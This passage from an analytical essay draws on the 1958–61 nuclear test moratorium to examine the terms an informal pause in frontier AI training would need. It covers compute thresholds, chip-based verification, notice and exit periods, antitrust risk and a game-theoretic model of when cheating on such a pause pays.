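| Leaving by surprise gains little beyond what open testing would have gained | Doubtful | A new model is useful at once |

Fear of blame restrained governments during the moratorium because none could resume large-scale testing in secret. A developer that secretly resumed training could delay the blame until it released the model, or avoid it by using the model only inside the company. Fear of blame would still restrain developers that watched each other closely, but it would do little to restrain a secret government programme.

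The most reassuring finding from the nuclear case, the one about surprise, is the least safe to apply to AI. The Soviet head start of less than eight months brought little advantage, partly because a new warhead still needed a missile to carry it. An AI developer can use a new model as soon as its training ends, including to help build the next one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in the present race, and eight months would be longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies.

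The importance of such a lead depends on whether it grows. If AI research keeps accelerating as models improve, a developer that left a pause early could pull further ahead every month. If progress slows, or if rivals can copy the new model's abilities within weeks of its release, the lead would fade much as the Soviet one did. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long a slowdown has to last, but both expect the acceleration to continue unless somebody restrains it. If they are right, the argument critics made in 1961 applies better to AI than it did to bombs.

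## What terms an informal AI pause would need

The nuclear powers could stop testing quickly in 1958 because they did not wait to agree on a text, but the lack of one later caused much of their trouble. AI developers and governments could also start a pause quickly by publishing separate pledges, but the pledges would need to share certain terms. Researchers have proposed versions of most of these terms, usually as parts of a treaty.

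### What stops

The 1958 pledges did not define a nuclear test. For AI, the easiest thing to limit is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to cover the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times the limit.

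In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer a threshold based on computing operations to a test of what a model can do. A developer can count operations before the model exists, whereas a capability test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. They admit that any fixed number becomes outdated as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year.

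Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with fewer operations. But Soviet and American scientists interpreted the same seismic records differently in 1959, and a panel on AI could also disagree. A pledge could lower the limit by two-thirds each year unless the panel agreed on another figure, so that a deadlock would not leave the limit fixed while training became more efficient.

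Exceptions for safety work need the same care. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check that they did. A pause could treat safety research similarly, with a published list of allowed methods, a maximum run size and a rule that no party can change the list or the limit on its own.

Another approach is to set limits based on how long a cheater would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, since that is the time available for others to respond. The limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran were meant to keep the country about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the equivalent time for AI.

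### Who decides that somebody has cheated

During the moratorium, each government used its own instruments to check whether its rivals were testing. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with declared chips, because few companies make advanced chips and a search for secret data centres might fail. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could start at once if governments let them in.

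Counting chips does not show how they are used, so Scher and Thiergart also suggest that data centres keep records of chip time. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a computing centre that both sides trusted, then check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain all but 100,000 of them, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the unexplained time allows about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about a third of the proposed ban's threshold, but three such months would exceed it, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time over the whole pause. They would also need the trusted centre, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of their methods to take years to develop.

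Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would fail because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. They want intelligence agencies to trace chip sales and power use, and they would ban keeping more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored buildings. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

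*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that as violations need less compute, detecting hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Current methods can find a large data centre but might miss a facility the size of a rack. Better algorithms reduce the compute a violation needs, so they weaken detection as well as the definition. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check such a ban, under which researchers could still run existing models for customers. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview many of them.

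Companies can accept some checks without waiting for governments. Amodei calls evaluators who work inside a company the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to supervisors stationed in banks. The evaluators would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry.

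Someone still has to decide what the findings mean. Scher and colleagues' agreement would be governed by a council that begins with the United States and China, and two members can deadlock as easily as the three-member council the Soviet Union wanted in 1961. Separate pledges cannot create a neutral judge, but they could specify in advance what follows an unexplained finding, such as publication, which George Allen proposed in 1959, and a visit within two weeks.

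### Notice and exit

The Soviet Union gave about a day's notice before it resumed testing in 1961, and none of its promises required more. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is short for a treaty, since about 70 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements were longer.

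The derivation does not cover a signatory that already has the chips and leaves because it sees an advantage. It could spend the four months preparing its run while everyone else hurried to do the same. A notice period would still make a surprise exit an obvious breach, which matters most when an agreement depends mainly on reputation, as Finke assumes.

Finke also recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. The compute limit could then rise in steps. A state could leave earlier only under extraordinary circumstances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to disclose such circumstances. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out conditions for its own termination.

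A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers who expect no renewal would spend the last months preparing to train. Seaborg worried instead that governments would keep extending any time limit, as Eisenhower did in 1959. Written conditions bind a government only loosely if it alone decides whether to enforce them. Finke considers giving that decision to an expert council, but expects states to resist because they might weigh the risks differently.

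### A developer who carries on

Nobody settled during the moratorium whether French tests released the Soviet Union from its promise. A pledge about AI could specify which outsiders matter and which of their actions, such as training a model above the limit, would release the parties.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They propose using that time to bring in other countries, offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment to states that stay out.

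Keeping methods secret may give a pausing leader more time than restricting chips. In a model by the economist Li Gan, a leader that pauses alone has 12 months before its follower catches up. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends this to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it to 13.3. The comparison leaves out what either measure would cost, and secrecy would also make it harder for the parties to reassure one another.

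### Responses short of leaving

From 1958 to 1961, a government that suspected cheating could do little except protest or leave the moratorium. Scher and colleagues propose a range of responses to states that pursue superintelligence, from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the work.

A numerical limit also makes a proportionate reply possible. If one party trained a model at three times the limit, the others could train one model of the same size and then stop again. The pledges would have to provide for this in advance, because an unannounced reply would look like the end of the pause. However, a matching model would be another dangerous model. Countries could instead impose extra inspections or temporarily cut off the violator's access to new chips, without exceeding the limit themselves. The planned American–Chinese hotline for AI incidents would at least let officials ask what had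 happened.

### Where competition law comes in

Antitrust law did not stand in the way when Eisenhower and Khrushchev stopped testing, but American companies that agree to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they based their case on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

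The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

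Most of the specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. One contributor pointed to a harder problem, the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to let safety justify a restraint on competition, and courts might also reject a safety defense of a joint slowdown.

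Antitrust law does leave some room for joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies can do more of it than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without one.

The legal risk therefore depends on the form of the pledge. It is lowest for a company that announces its own pause, because that company has made no agreement with anyone, and highest for a joint limit on training runs. A pledge like those of 1958, when each government promised to stop testing if the others did, falls in between, because a court might treat such an offer between companies as an invitation to agree. A shared evaluator could also create risk by passing one company's training plans to another. A law binding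 every developer, as Amodei now proposes, would remove most of these problems, because the companies would be following a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

### Preparing in the open

Seaborg complained in 1961 that a country could observe the moratorium while preparing to leave it. An AI pause can require countries to declare such preparations, but much of the preparation to resume training would be open and legal anyway. Companies would keep installing chips to serve customers, and could later use the same chips to train a new model.

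*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. The leader has just built an AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind. Both freeze the abilities of their models, continue safety research and keep adding chips, so compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

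A follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause. It learns quickly from the leader at first, but there is less to learn as the gap closes, so it covers the last stretch mostly through its own slower research.

If the follower instead waits two years before cheating, the gap is the same, but compute has doubled four times and is 16 times as large. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's research now runs four times as fast. The slow last stretch becomes much shorter, and the follower catches up in 5.74 months, leaving the leader less than half as much time to react as before.

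Whether the agreement survives depends on what monitoring costs and what cheating is worth. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both keep the pause;
- 3.2 if it cheats and succeeds;
- 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheat gets if monitors catch it in time;
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

A country that cheats has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*, where *p* is its chance of being caught. An honest pause is worth 2.5, which equals the payoff from cheating when *p* is about 0.32, so monitors need to catch only about one cheat in three in time. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause over a race, and neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a secret programme and has a 32 per cent chance of finding one within 6.89 months. If the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months,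 adequate monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

| Month of the pause | Compute, relative to the start | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average time to discovery needed to deter cheating (months) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 4 | 8.61 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 8 | 7.10 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 | 15 | No |

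The limit falls at month 18.9, just over halfway through the 36-month pause in the example. The nuclear moratorium lasted longer than 18.9 months, and the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause, which Gan uses as a test case, lasts five years. A fixed standard for detection would also fail, because finding a cheat within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late for one who begins at month 12 and needs only 8.61 months.

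Gan therefore suggests tightening detection standards over time or scheduling an earlier restart. The two countries could also commit to equal safety research, which would make the pause safer and so worth more to both. That would move the limit to month 25.5.

A more direct remedy is to stop adding chips. With compute growth set to zero, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, which never gets shorter. But a freeze would limit how many customers companies could serve, and inspectors would have to find new hidden chips as well as count the declared ones.

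### How much rests on the assumptions

Catch-up time falls because compute grows, but the date depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Changing other inputs also shifts the date considerably.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
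| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| AI takes twice as long to surpass all human experts at full speed | 19.1 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never starts |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |

The value of successful cheating matters just as much. If it rose from 3.2 to a little over 3.9 while the other payoffs stayed the same, the agreement would work only if the follower needed more than 12 months to catch up, so it could not begin. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide everything might well put the value above 3.9.

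The row on equal compute is discouraging for the leading American companies, which are only months apart. Even at the start, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement between the two can begin if the cost of monitoring is halved. Companies may be able to do that, since they can admit a resident evaluator far more easily than rival states can.

Other assumptions concern cheating and monitoring. Gan treats temporary overtaking as decisive, but in the same example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The model also assumes that monitors' findings are public and true. The records of 1959 were less clear and less widely accepted, and disputed findings would shorten the pause. The model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets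 inspectors might learn, which were the main Soviet objection to control posts.

The threat to restart can also fail to deter cheating. The payoffs assume milder dangers than the scenario they accompany, in which an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the payoffs used that figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating in the first months would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the rival would have no reason to believe the threat. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A country worried enough about AI to pause may be unwilling to punish cheating by racing, which is a strong reason to agree on smaller penalties.

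Gan's general finding is more robust than the date. In every variant that gave the countries any time to respond, that time was shorter after two years than at the start. Komer worried about the same trend in 1961.

### Pause first or verify first

Advocates of moving quickly argue that delay makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread, governments may build secret facilities, and companies may train a model that is dangerous just to run. The full agreement they propose would need extensive inspection, but they would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and build up to it. Geoffrey Irving's plan would start even sooner, with one company stopping on its own.

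Others want verification in place before anyone relies on a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that rules without verification invite secret evasion. In Gan's game, if there is no monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification methods can help bring about agreements. Amodei takes a position between the two camps. He lists resident evaluators as his first step but does not insist on the order, and Anthropic has begun short waits while evaluators are still starting work.

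The moratorium lends considerable support to those who would pause before verification is in place. As far as anyone knows, it held without a single working control post, and the Soviet Union made its best inspection offers while it lasted. Gorbachev's later testing pause also helped bring American monitoring instruments to Soviet soil, because he wanted them there.

The moratorium ended without an agreement on inspections, which advocates of verifying first can cite in their favor. But resuming tests did not produce one either, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for banning the tests they could detect from afar. Outsiders cannot detect an AI training run from afar, so that compromise is not available for an AI pause.

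Eisenhower's offer of August 1958 tried to combine both approaches, but nobody could have built the control network within the year he promised. An AI pause could set conditions that parties can meet in time. They could declare their chips in the first month and admit inspectors to count them within six, since neither step needs new technology. They could then start accounting for chip time. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device for existing chips in under two years. On Gan's figures, that would leave little time, if any, to use it, because the agreement's drawbacks start to outweigh its benefits at about month 19, even with monitoring from the first day.

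The pledges would also have to say what happens if a party misses a deadline. Raising the compute limit by a step would loosen the restraint that the late party wanted from its rivals, without forcing anyone to abandon the pause.
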